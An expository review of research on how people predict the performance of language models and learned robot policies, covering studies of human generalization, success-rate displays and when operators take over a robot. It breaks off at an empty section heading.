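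## Judging whether a general-purpose model can do an untried task

People often ask a general-purpose model, such as a chatbot or a robot foundation model, to do something nobody has tried, so its trainer can't find every failure by testing it beforehand. People have to predict how it will do from its results on other tasks, and how well they can predict depends on how far success or failure at one task carries over to another.

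### From one answer to another

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. Each participant read a question and estimated the chance that a language model would answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two widely used test collections, which covered academic subjects, law, business and puzzles meant to be hard for language models. The survey collected 18,972 judgments.

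Vafa and colleagues call the pattern behind these judgments the human generalization function,

*b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*).

This is the probability a person gives to model *f* answering question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to another question, *x*′.

For most pairs of questions picked at random, people didn't change their estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that might change people's minds, and mostly asked about those. As a result, the survey over-represents pairs of questions that people see as connected.

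People revised their estimates in fairly predictable ways. BERT picked out which of two question pairs had changed people's estimates about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule based only on whether the model's first answer was right. People also seemed to revise more often after wrong answers. On random pairs, BERT estimated the chance of a revision at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. That would make sense if people rank questions by difficulty, because failing an easy question casts doubt on a model's ability to answer harder ones, while passing it is only weak evidence that the model can answer them.

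### How a stronger model can serve people worse

Vafa and colleagues give an example of two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. A user who tries both may correctly conclude that the first is only good for arithmetic, but wrongly assume that the second can do any mathematics.

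Suppose the user has 100 questions of each kind. The user gives the first model only the arithmetic questions, and it answers all 100 correctly. The user gives the second model all 300, and it answers 200 correctly and 100 wrongly. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm, the second model has no net benefit, even though it does at least as well as the first on every question.

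To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations fitted each of eight models:

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*).

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is the person's estimate of the probability that it will. The person earns credit for a high *b* when the model is right and for a low *b* when it is wrong. The weight *α* sets how much mistakes matter. Someone with that weight should use the model only if *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*), which is 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99. The researchers divided the result by the highest possible score, so it runs from 0 to 1.

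GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at the 50% threshold (0.569) but the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379), where Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. A stronger model answers more of the first questions correctly, which probably leads people to expect correct answers to later questions that it fails. Llama-2 70B, for example, worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic.

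The measured effect is small, though. At the 99% threshold, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model gets wrong, so the scores imply that people would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed, and Alpaca about 61%. The scores also average people's beliefs without applying the threshold, and someone who required 99% certainty but felt 62% sure wouldn't use either model. BERT predicted these beliefs for 500 sampled pairs of questions. The calculus example shows that a stronger model can serve people worse, but these scores are weak evidence that GPT-4 did.

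### Expecting one general ability

People might assume that a model can do any mathematics partly because they expect an AI system to be about equally good at everything. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found signs of this in January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. They had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate on each topic as the human partners.

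A third of the participants never learned any scores. On average, they expected a human partner to beat them by 0.8 of a question out of 12, and an AI partner by 3.0. The other participants saw both real scores after every set. Their estimates changed quickly over the first four to six sets, then slowly. At the end, people with a high-scoring partner still rated an AI system about 0.6 of a question above an equally accurate person.

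Participants noticed that their partners were better at some topics than others. But they expected an AI system's scores on the four topics to be much more strongly correlated than a person's, when the actual correlations were about the same. After the first round, people with a low-scoring AI partner lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their estimates had already been too low.

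Current language models would beat most people at trivia, so expecting the AI to win is no longer much of a mistake. But people still seem to transfer their impressions between topics. In the 2026 experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the simulated AI system was right 30% of the time about grammar, 60% about travel plans and 90% about pictures. Participants carried over part of their accuracy estimate from one task to the next. Someone who finished the picture task thinking the system was 85% accurate would start the travel task with an estimate 15 to 20 points higher than someone who finished the grammar task thinking it was 35% accurate.

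Biswas and colleagues treat judging a model afresh on each task as the rational choice. But if models that do well at one task tend to do well at others, it makes sense to base some of the judgment on earlier tasks. A user who has seen a model handle only grammar also has little else to go on.

### What is hard for people

As with image classifiers, people tend to assume that what is hard for a person is hard for a language model. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of them, and the average person solved 67%. ChatGPT was no more likely to solve the problems that people found easy than the ones they found hard.

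Researchers paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results on problems and 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their forecast of success by 6.5 points for the person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Accurate forecasts for ChatGPT would have stayed about the same. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one.

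In a second experiment, 117 participants had a chance to unlearn this assumption. Each chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI system, and saw the result each time. The problems came in two colours. People solved 78% of the easy colour and 23% of the hard colour, while the AI system solved 66% of both. Participants then had to assign ten more problems of each colour. Giving the easy ones to a person and the hard ones to the AI system would solve 14.4 of the 20 on average, compared with 13.2 for giving them all to the AI system.

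Most participants divided the problems correctly, but the proportion depended on how the researchers presented the AI system. When it had a name and its answers appeared as if someone were typing, 55% divided the problems correctly and 34% gave them all to the AI system. When the researchers described it as a "black box", 73% divided them correctly and 15% gave them all to the AI system. So people can learn that a machine's strengths differ from a person's, at least when colours mark the two kinds of problem and they get immediate feedback on each choice.

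Dreyfuss and Raux also showed 905 current or expectant parents real conversations in which a parenting chatbot, which was very accurate overall, had misunderstood a question. Some were mistakes a person might make, such as advising where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. Others were stranger, such as answering with advice on baby food. Parents had rated the two kinds of answer equally useless. People who saw the stranger mistakes lowered their estimates of the chatbot's performance by 80% more than those who saw the humanlike ones, and fewer of them asked for a link to it (39%, compared with 49%).

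These results seem to conflict with the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, in which people bid about the same for an AI tool whether it had failed on simple diagrams or complex ones. They suggest that people may accept odd errors if the pattern is clear. Participants saw the ten attempts roughly in order of difficulty, so both patterns were easy to spot. A parent who sees a chatbot confuse car seats with baby food has no pattern to learn from and so has reason to doubt everything else it says.

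### Easy questions that current models still fail

Most of these experiments used models that are now several generations old. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google measured how current models fail on questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 groups of four questions. The questions in a group test the same skill, with small changes to the wording or picture. At least three of four people had solved the first question in each group. The researchers then put every question to each of 18 models six times.

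OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time, failing about one attempt in 45, even though the researchers had kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Someone who always predicted success would rarely be wrong, and would see very few failures to learn from.

Failing one question was a poor sign that a model would fail similar ones. When one of the 12 best models had any trouble with a group of four similar questions, it usually failed only one and got the other three right on all six attempts. This was true of 61% to 85% of such groups, depending on the model. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon could be expected to answer all four questions correctly four times each in 80.5% of groups, close to the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four questions were unrelated. A user who sees it miscount the mugs therefore learns little about whether it will miscount in the next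 picture.

Other models' failures on exactly the same question were a better clue. In one group of four questions about the positions of objects, 15 of the 18 models failed one question, and 78 of the 108 attempts were wrong. The other three questions together produced only 11 wrong answers. Something about that question evidently causes trouble, but a person who finds all four easy has no obvious way to tell which one it is.

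How hard people found these questions was a misleading guide to how hard models found them. Across 19 kinds of question, models tended to do worse where people did better, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models.

The researchers' choice of questions probably exaggerates this contrast, because they discarded questions that every model in their first trials could answer reliably, and they tested people and models on overlapping but different sets. Kang and colleagues used less specialised questions about everyday pictures and found that the more accurate models tended to miss the same questions as people. People's sense of difficulty may therefore predict a model's failures reasonably well on ordinary questions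 but still miss the rare simple question that the model gets wrong.

### Sixteen household tasks for a robot

*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, by Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), tested how people without expertise in robotics judge tasks they have never seen a robot attempt. The researchers recruited 112 people online and analysed the answers of 101, excluding those who did not finish or who repeatedly failed checks that they had read the information.

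The 16 tasks were mostly kitchen chores, such as moving a banana to a sink or closing an oven door. They came from published evaluations of three learned policies, OpenVLA, Baku and MDT, on real robot arms. For each task, participants saw the request, a still picture of the robot before it started and up to four pieces of information:

- the robot's estimated success rate on the task
- the robot's estimate of how it was most likely to fail
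- its success rate on a related task
- a way it had failed on the related task

Every participant saw all 16 combinations of including or leaving out these four items, each paired at random with one of the tasks. They rated statements about the robot on a five-point scale and then watched a video of it succeeding or failing. The researchers chose the video at random according to the robot's measured success rate, so if it had succeeded in four attempts out of five, each participant had an 80% chance of seeing it succeed.

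The researchers presented measured success rates and observed failures as if they were the robots' own predictions. This made the information accurate, but a robot's actual estimates would probably be worse. Some evidence for this comes from language models. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), researchers asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its overall success rate, although most tended to give higher estimates for the tasks they went on to solve.

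### Forecasts below the base rate

Sheidlower and colleagues inferred participants' forecasts from how much they agreed with the statement "I am confident the robot will be able to successfully perform this task," rather than asking directly whether the robot would succeed. They counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as predicting success, and every other answer, including "neutral", as predicting failure.

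Only the estimated success rate significantly improved these forecasts. People who saw it were right 61.9% of the time.

The paper doesn't compare its reported 61.9% with a base-rate guess, but its appendix lists the success rates for all 16 tasks. The table below shows that figure alongside scores calculated from those rates.

| How the forecast was made | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| People who saw the estimated success rate (reported) | 61.9% |
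| Always "success" (calculated) | 65.9% |
| "Success" if the task's own rate is above 50% (calculated) | 75.9% |
| "Success" if the task's own rate is at least 80% (calculated) | 66.6% |
| "Success" if the related task's rate is above 50% (calculated) | 49.1% |

Participants were told the robot's true success rates, yet they scored 4 points below the expected score for always predicting success. The best expected score using those rates was 75.9%, which a person could reach just by predicting failure on the four tasks with rates of 20% or 40% and success on all the others.

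The participants may have understood the odds better than this suggests. A person who thinks a robot has a 60% chance of success should predict success if forced to choose, but may not feel "confident" about it. One participant wrote that an estimate below 70% "felt iffy". Someone who read every figure correctly but felt confident only at 80% or above would score 66.6%, hardly more than the base rate (see the table).

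How the study counted neutral answers could explain the whole gap. If a fifth of the answers were neutral and the robot succeeded in 60% of those cases, counting them as predictions of success would raise the participants' accuracy by 4 points, to the same 65.9% as always saying "success". The study therefore doesn't show whether people who know a robot's success rate predict better than the base rate.

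The study does show that people take success rates into account. Higher rates made them more willing to trust the robot and more comfortable having it do the task at home. When they were most confident, answering "strongly agree", the estimated success rate averaged only about 76%, which Sheidlower and colleagues regard as a possible sign of overconfidence. But "strongly agree" has no numerical value, so it's hard to say how overconfident they were.

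### When similar tasks have different success rates

Success rates on related tasks did not significantly improve the forecasts, but 84% of participants called these rates useful, more than for any other kind of information. Fewer participants (79%) called the robot's estimate for the task itself useful.

The appendix suggests why the related rates didn't help. Three members of the laboratory who didn't know what the study was about matched each task with the one that needed the most similar skills. Their matches look sensible, but tasks with high success rates tended to be matched with tasks that had low ones. The correlation between the two rates, calculated from the appendix, is about −0.5. One robot put a can of soup in the refrigerator in four attempts out of five, but a bottle of tea in only one out of five. Predictions based on the related task's rate would have been right 49% of the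 time, slightly less often than chance.

This doesn't mean related tasks are always misleading. In nine of the 16 cases, the related task came from a different policy on a different robot, although participants read that "the robot" had attempted it before. For example, closing an oven door was a task for Baku, but the related task, pushing down a toaster lever, came from MDT's evaluation. Most of the rates also came from only five attempts. A robot that succeeds half the time on average has a 19% chance of succeeding in at least four of five attempts, so even the difference between the soup and the tea could be luck. A fairer test would use one policy and many more attempts.

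In their written answers, 31 participants said they preferred real data from related tasks and 30 preferred the estimates. Nineteen said the value of the real data depended on how similar the tasks were. One participant would "disregard the information and just use my gut" if the tasks weren't similar.

### Why people want to know how a robot fails

Many participants also found the descriptions of failures useful (63% for the estimated failure and 71% for the failure on a related task), but neither description significantly improved their forecasts.

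This is likely because people may learn from a description how a robot fails without learning whether it will. For the soup, participants read that the robot might grasp the can and then halt. For the tea, they read that it might try to pick up the wrong object. They couldn't tell from these descriptions that the robot failed four times as often with the tea. Fifteen of the 16 tasks had a failure to describe, so having a description also gave participants little warning.

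But knowing how a robot fails can help someone decide whether to let it try. The robot failed equally often at closing the oven door and at lifting the lid off a pan. When it failed, it left the door open or dropped the lid back onto the pan. Someone with a glass lid might accept a 20% chance that the robot leaves the door open, but not a 20% chance that it drops the lid.

Sheidlower and colleagues give the example of a robot putting away a vase. A person who knows the robot might drop it can watch closely and be ready to catch it. The description could therefore help people step in during a run, even if it doesn't help them predict success beforehand. The study measured only forecasts of success, so it could not have detected this benefit.

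Participants in a smaller study with a physical robot asked for similar information. Fourteen people in the lobby of a university building watched an arm repeatedly try to put cans of soup on a shelf. The arm used Diffusion Policy, the same kind of policy that learned to pause in Cowling's experiment. The arm usually succeeded, but it sometimes hovered over a can, pushed one into the shelf or dropped one on the table.

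Most of the 14 participants found all four kinds of information useful. There was no significant difference between the four kinds, but one could easily go undetected in so small a group. Watching a real arm seemed to make people think about the consequences of failure. One worried about a can damaging their ceramic tile floor, and another asked whether a failure would hurt anyone. The participants didn't predict individual attempts, so the study doesn't show whether seeing the robot in person improves forecasts.

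Published evaluations often give only a success rate. Sheidlower and colleagues call on robotics researchers to routinely report failure cases, including the most common and the worst. They also recommend giving users access to a robot's record on earlier tasks and designing robots to behave predictably on new tasks.

Useful reports of failures would need more attempts than many evaluations include. For seven of the 16 tasks, the robot had failed only once in five attempts, so the "most likely" failure that participants read about was the only one on record. A failure that happens in 5% of attempts has a 23% chance of appearing in five attempts. An evaluator would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

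## Operators with a takeover control watching a learned robot policy

People who can't tell beforehand whether a robot will succeed may still be able to predict a failure once the robot starts to move. Under human-gated intervention, a person watches the policy run, takes control when the robot goes wrong or seems about to, and returns control when the problem has passed. Engineers use the recorded correction as training data. The recording also shows when the person took over, so researchers can look for signs of whether people foresaw a failure or only reacted to it.

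Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues developed this arrangement and tested it on simulated and real driving in *HG-DAgger* (2018). In an earlier method, DAgger, an expert supplied the right action at each moment without fully controlling the vehicle. The steering seemed to lag, which probably made the expert's actions worse, so the researchers gave the expert complete control after each takeover. *No Free Checker* (2026) contrasts human-gated systems with robot-gated ones, in which software decides when to ask for help. Takeover times in robot-gated systems therefore don't measure the operator's foresight.

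In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues, 2025), a robot scoops rice from one bowl into another. If it is about to spill the rice, the operator squeezes a trigger on a handheld controller, steers the scoop to the second bowl and releases the trigger. A policy trained on 20 full demonstrations moved an average of 4 grams in 45 seconds. Adding 20 more full demonstrations raised this to 20 grams, while adding 20 recorded takeovers raised it to 35 and took less time to record. Ingelhag and colleagues argue that even the most skilled operators struggle to anticipate a policy's failures when they record demonstrations. During a run, though, their operator could evidently recognise trouble that the original demonstrations hadn't covered.

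Recognising trouble takes time, however. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) reports that operators took over, on average, about 2 seconds after a robot's unwanted behaviour began. The robot carried out roughly 15 actions in that time. An operator who had foreseen the behaviour could have taken over before it started.

### Takeovers after a loss of progress

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) analysed takeovers in much more detail. Eight people experienced in operating robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks that involved picking up, placing or assembling objects. The 24 runs contained about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 transitions (single steps of the robot's movement). Participants watched two camera views and steered with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves in three dimensions. The robot was learning by trial and error as they watched, so its policy kept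 changing.

The researchers trained a separate expert policy for each task and used it to estimate how well the robot was doing at each moment. Their measure was *V*\*(*s*), the value of being in situation *s* if the expert policy acted from then on. The only reward was for completing the task, and each step of delay reduced its value by 1%. A situation *d* steps from success therefore has a value of about 0.99<sup>*d*</sup>, which is 0.90 at ten steps and 0.37 at a hundred.

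They also estimated the expert policy's *Q* value for each action, *Q*\*(*s*, *a*). The value of the robot's action, divided by that of the best action, was almost the same whether or not someone took over, which suggests that people weren't taking over as soon as the robot chose a bad action. Before a takeover, however, *V*\* had typically levelled off or fallen, and recent progress was lower than at other times for every participant on every task.

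The comparison of single actions is weaker evidence than it looks, because one bad action hardly lowers the measured value unless it does lasting harm, such as dropping an object. An action that wastes two steps still has 98% of the best action's value, even if an onlooker can plainly see that it is wrong.

The loss of progress is more informative. Someone who saw the gripper heading for the wrong side of a can and could tell that the robot would fail could take over before *V*\* fell. Takeovers that follow a plateau or a fall in *V*\* suggest that people were mostly responding to problems they could already see. But the study's protocol may have encouraged this, because participants were supposed to step in when they judged the robot's behaviour unsuccessful or its progress insufficient.

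### Working through the progress model

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned their finding into a simple model of when a person takes over:

takeover probability at time *t* = *α* if *V*\*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>) − *V*\*(*s*<sub>*t*−*k*</sub>) < *δ*, and *β* otherwise.

Here *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the current situation and *s*<sub>*t*−*k*</sub> is the situation *k* steps earlier. The difference between their values is the robot's recent progress. If progress is below the threshold *δ*, the person takes over with probability *α*. Otherwise the probability is *β*, which allows for takeovers that the model can't explain. The researchers tried many combinations of *k* and *δ* on the human data. Their published settings are *k* = 9, *δ* = −0.158, *α* = 0.599 and *β* = 0.377.

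Suppose a robot reaches for a can, stops, knocks the can away and stops again. The values below follow from the 1% discount.

| Step | What has happened | Steps from success | *V*\* | Change over nine steps | Takeover probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Robot has moved towards the can | 51 | 0.60 | +0.05 | 0.377 |
| 18 | Robot has stopped | 51 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.377 |
| 27 | Robot has knocked the can away | 90 | 0.40 | −0.19 | 0.599 |
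| 36 | Robot has stopped again | 90 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.377 |

With these settings, *δ* is negative, so the model counts a robot as stalled only if *V*\* falls by more than 0.158 within nine steps. Standing still isn't enough. A robot 51 steps from success would have to end up more than 81 steps away, which would take an obvious setback such as losing the can. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe people as taking over when progress stalls, but their fitted threshold is met only when progress drops sharply. People who wait for such a drop are reacting to a failure that has already begun.

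The two probabilities are harder to interpret. If *β* were the chance of a takeover at each step, someone watching a robot work normally would have a 91% chance of taking over within five steps, but people waited far longer than that.

The researchers also tested the model on human data they hadn't used to fit it. They compared it with a rule based on the quality of the robot's current action and with random guesses that predicted takeovers as often as people made them. The random guesses were right 8.4% of the time, which implies that people intervened at 84 of every 1,000 moments. The numbers below are calculated from the researchers' reported scores.

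| Rule | Interventions caught, of 84 | False alarms, of 916 |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 51 | 239 |
| Quality of the current action | 38 | 293 |
| Random guesses | 7 | 77 |

A rule based on recent progress predicted interventions best, but people intervened at fewer than one in five of the moments it flagged. Always predicting "no intervention" would have been right 91.6% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the progress rule, but would have missed every intervention. The quality of the current action also predicted interventions better than chance, so people apparently didn't ignore it.

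Teegavarapu and colleagues built their model mainly to stand in for human supervisors when testing training methods in simulation. It ranked six methods in the same order as experiments with four people had, which makes it useful to developers. But a model can rank training methods correctly without capturing what a supervisor expects.

People's corrections were often poor. On average, the actions people chose during takeovers implied a route to success 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30% of the segments under human control, the robot ended up further from success than it had started. These results would fit operators having to act before they had worked out what was wrong. But the robot may also have left them in awkward positions, or they may have had another plan, such as approaching an object from the left when the policy had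 been learning to grasp it from the right.

### Comparing the robot's next move with one's own

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, instead model people as taking over because of what they expect the robot to do next. They point out that an operator usually has to decide before seeing the robot's action, so the operator must predict it from a mental model of the robot and compare it with what they would do themselves.

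If *a* is the action the person would take in situation *s*, and *a*′ is an action they expect from the robot, then

takeover probability = Φ(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − average *Q*(*s*, *a*′) − *c*).

*Q* is again the value of an action, and *c* represents the effort of taking over. The average covers all the actions the person thinks the robot might take. The function Φ, from the normal distribution, turns the result into a probability, giving 50% for 0, 84% for 1 and 16% for −1. The overall chance of a takeover is the average of this probability over the actions the person might choose.

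Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a kitchen counter. Suppose the operator expects the robot to hit the jar, and rates that outcome at 6 and steering away at 8. If *c* is 1, the total is 1 and the operator takes over with a probability of 84%. If the jar is plastic, the operator might rate hitting it at 7.5, and the probability falls to 31%. If the jar is glass but the operator wrongly expects the robot to stop in time, and rates that at 8, the probability is only 16%. The robot will then probably hit the jar because the operator didn't foresee what it would do.

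To test the model, the researchers asked ten people to supervise a real robot arm as it tried to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole. The participants first watched three runs by the initial policy, which couldn't complete the task. In later runs, they could take over at any time with a game controller. In one experiment they supervised five runs before the policy was retrained, and in the other, two runs in each of five rounds, with retraining after every round.

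People intervened at about 30% to 40% of moments, so always predicting "no intervention" would have been right about 60% to 70% of the time. The model predicted interventions more accurately than that, and more accurately than a neural network trained on interventions from earlier rounds.

But the model infers the participants' expectations of the robot from their takeovers. Nobody asked them what they expected, and different explanations can fit the same behaviour. In the glass jar example, rating the expected collision at 7 instead of 6 makes a takeover less likely by exactly as much as raising the effort *c* from 1 to 2. Korkmaz and Bıyık set *c* in advance for each task, so if someone holds back because taking over is a nuisance, the model may overestimate how well they expected the robot to do.

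Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model leaves out people who deliberately wait because the robot can still recover. It also assumes that people have an accurate mental model of the robot. Most of the experiments with classifiers and game-playing agents give reason to doubt that assumption.

*Q-OIL* explains takeovers by the recent past, while *MILE* explains them by the expected future. Teegavarapu and colleagues didn't include the *MILE* model in their prediction test. They compared their own rule with one that used the actual quality of the robot's action, not what a person expected. Both accounts could be partly right. An operator may take over after a setback because they use the last few seconds to predict the next few, since a robot that has just lost hold of a can twice may well lose it again.

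### The cost of taking over late

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) studied people supervising simulated cars on a motorway, at a roundabout and at a junction. Sometimes supervisors didn't react in time. Sometimes they could see the car slowly making a mistake but seemed to wait in case it recovered. In other cases, they took control too late to prevent a crash.

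After each takeover, the supervisor rated the delay from 1 to 4. A rating of 1 meant the car had made a minor mistake, and 2 included mistakes that would lead to a crash within ten steps. At 3, only an immediate takeover could save the car. At 4, the car had already crashed or the supervisor couldn't prevent a crash.

Only the delays caused by not noticing a problem are clear failures of foresight. A supervisor who watches a small error grow has already noticed it, but may misjudge whether the car will recover. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often each kind of delay occurred. They also asked supervisors to tolerate larger errors as training went on, to imitate people's growing trust in an improving policy. Supervisors were often late unintentionally, but the experiment can't show how late they would have been without that instruction.

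Supervisors seem to have known afterwards how late they had been. Zhu and colleagues used the ratings to train a policy to avoid the situations that led to takeovers. On the motorway, 34% of its runs ended in a crash or with the car off the road. This rose to 58% when they replaced the ratings with the delays the supervisors had been asked to aim for. The ratings therefore contained useful information, but the supervisors might not have been able to give the same ratings in advance.

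The researchers used a simulated humanoid robot to measure the harm caused by delayed takeovers. The robot was too difficult for people to control, so an expert policy took over instead, after a short, medium or long delay. Each learned policy trained on the same amount of expert data.

| Delay before the expert took over | Average reward after training | Termination score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
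| Short | 4,165 | 2.14 |
| Medium | 3,714 | 4.33 |
| Long | 3,343 | 6.69 |

Long delays reduced the reward by 20% and roughly tripled the termination score, which measures how often attempts end early. These figures measure how much worse the robot learned, so they don't include any damage it might do while the operator hesitates. A late correction shows the robot how to escape from a serious error, but may not teach it to avoid the error. In Zhu and colleagues' example, if a supervisor takes over just before a robot hits a tree, the robot may learn to avoid trees but still veer off its path.

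Taking over too early can also make the training data less useful. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated robot that had to open a drawer, grasp an object and put it somewhere else. The object lay at an angle the policy hadn't been trained on. A scripted expert took over at one of six fixed steps and finished the task. The researchers then retrained copies of the policy, using the same number of expert actions each time. The retrained policy succeeded 42% of the time when the expert had taken over immediately, and 78% when it had taken over at step 80.

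Zhao and colleagues explain that if the expert takes over immediately, much of the recording shows things the policy can already do, such as opening the drawer. If the expert takes over too late, the recording may miss part of the grasp that the policy needs to learn. The best moment is shortly before the difficult part. This is consistent with the humanoid results, because Zhu and colleagues measured delay from the robot's errors, while Zhao and colleagues counted steps from the start of the run.

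An operator who knew from the start that the robot would fail at the grasp could have a good reason to let it open the drawer first. Takeover times might not distinguish this operator from one who noticed the problem only when the gripper reached the object.

Most of Zhao and colleagues' other experiments compare their automatic trigger with a simulated human supervisor programmed to take over when a failure occurs. The automatic trigger usually produced better policies. But the simulated supervisor took over late because it was designed to react to failures, so its delays are not evidence that real people can't foresee them.

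### Why operators wait

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked operators why they stepped in when they did. Twenty-seven people supervised a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnels. The robot ran conventional navigation software, not a learned policy. Everyone saw the same recorded movements and could step in once per tunnel by giving the robot a new destination.

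The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 people with some experience and the five with a lot. More experienced operators gave the robot time to free itself. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because "it sometimes figures out an issue after that amount of time."

Waiting before intervening seems to have helped. The researchers ran the simulation forward from each intervention to see how much of the tunnel the robot would explore. It explored significantly more after interventions by the two more experienced groups than after interventions by novices, whose interventions were not significantly different from leaving the robot alone. However, the analysis counted each person's four tunnels as separate observations, which makes these differences look more certain than they are. The experienced operators also chose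 better places to send the robot, so their timing may not explain their results.

Novices were still about as confident as experienced operators. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced operators 6.8 and the intermediate group 4.2. An early takeover by a confident operator is therefore poor evidence that the operator understands the robot.

In one tunnel, the failure was harder to predict. The robot didn't get stuck until late in the mission, when it chose a long passage it had already explored over a short, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. Operators get little warning when a robot moves steadily in the wrong direction, though this mistake may waste more time than briefly hitting a wall.

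Waiting can be sensible even when an operator thinks the robot may well fail. Suppose a stuck robot has a 60% chance of freeing itself within five seconds, and a takeover takes the operator ten seconds. An operator who waits spends five seconds and then has a 40% chance of needing the takeover, for an average of nine seconds, compared with ten for taking over immediately. If the robot were holding a glass jar over a hard floor, the same odds would justify an immediate takeover.

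### Corrections checked against what the robot would have done

When an operator takes over, usually nobody finds out whether the robot would have failed, so it is hard to tell whether the takeover was needed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* by scripting the robot's movements, including where it would put each object. They told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections. Bansal and colleagues had similarly scripted Marvin's errors.

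Sixty people each watched a real robot arm try to place 64 coloured shapes in matching holes. They could grab the arm and guide it at any time. The robot was set to succeed in 75% of trials for half of the people and 25% for the other half. When it was set to fail, it headed for a hole of the wrong colour or missed the holes.

Wang and colleagues found that people were more likely to withhold necessary corrections from the worse robot and to give unnecessary ones to the better robot. They had expected the opposite, that people would trust the better robot too much and miss some of its failures, and would correct the worse robot when it didn't need help.

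Both mistakes are surprising because they go against the base rate. The worse robot was due to fail in 48 of its 64 trials, so someone who corrected it every time would have been right 75% of the time. People may have grown tired of pushing the arm or lost hope of teaching it, so a missing correction wouldn't necessarily mean they expected the robot to succeed. An unnecessary correction is a little easier to interpret, since it suggests that the person either expected a failure or disliked how the robot was moving.

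These results also cast doubt on the idea, built into Zhu and colleagues' experiment, that trust makes people slower to step in. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that people tended to correct the robot earlier when it seemed more competent.

That paper analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people using the same task. Many people waited until the robot had nearly finished its movement. Early corrections made up only 6.5% of the data, too few for the researchers to analyse separately. People may have corrected late because they couldn't tell much sooner which hole the robot was aiming for, especially as some participants saw movements designed to hide its target.

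Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald trained a model to predict when people would step in and, like Teegavarapu and colleagues, found that the robot's recent behaviour mattered as well as its current position. But the two studies differ on whether progress matters. Removing the distance to the correct hole from the model's inputs improved most of its predictions, while removing the robot's direction or the efficiency of its path often made them worse. The scripted arm moved smoothly even towards the wrong hole, so people had to judge where it was going. The robots in *Q-OIL* were still learning and could fumble or lose an object, which is easier to notice.

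### What takeover times can't settle

The 2-second delay, the losses of progress before takeovers and the many late corrections are better evidence that people recognise failures in progress than that they foresee them. But each has another possible explanation, and none of these studies asked operators to predict whether a run would fail.

A particular problem is that the robots in *Q-OIL* kept learning during each run, so a weakness participants had just noticed might disappear a few minutes later and a new one might take its place, as happened when an update moved Marvin's errors. Operators might anticipate failures much better after a week with a policy that stayed the same. The samples are also small, with eight people in *Q-OIL*, all of whom had operated robots before, and ten in *MILE*.

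A better test would stop a run at random moments and ask the operator for the probability that the robot will fail within the next five seconds. In a simulator, researchers could then let the policy continue many times from the same point and compare the operator's answer with the actual failure rate. They could also let the policy continue from the point of each takeover to find out how many takeovers were necessary. This would separate what operators expect from how willing they are to step in.

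Zhao and colleagues use a simpler check that might also work on a real robot. They treat a takeover as late if the expert's first movement undoes what the robot has just done, and as early if the policy would have made nearly the same movements as the expert. With human operators, this check would show whether they stepped in before the robot went wrong, but not when they first expected trouble.

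### Showing the operator the next move

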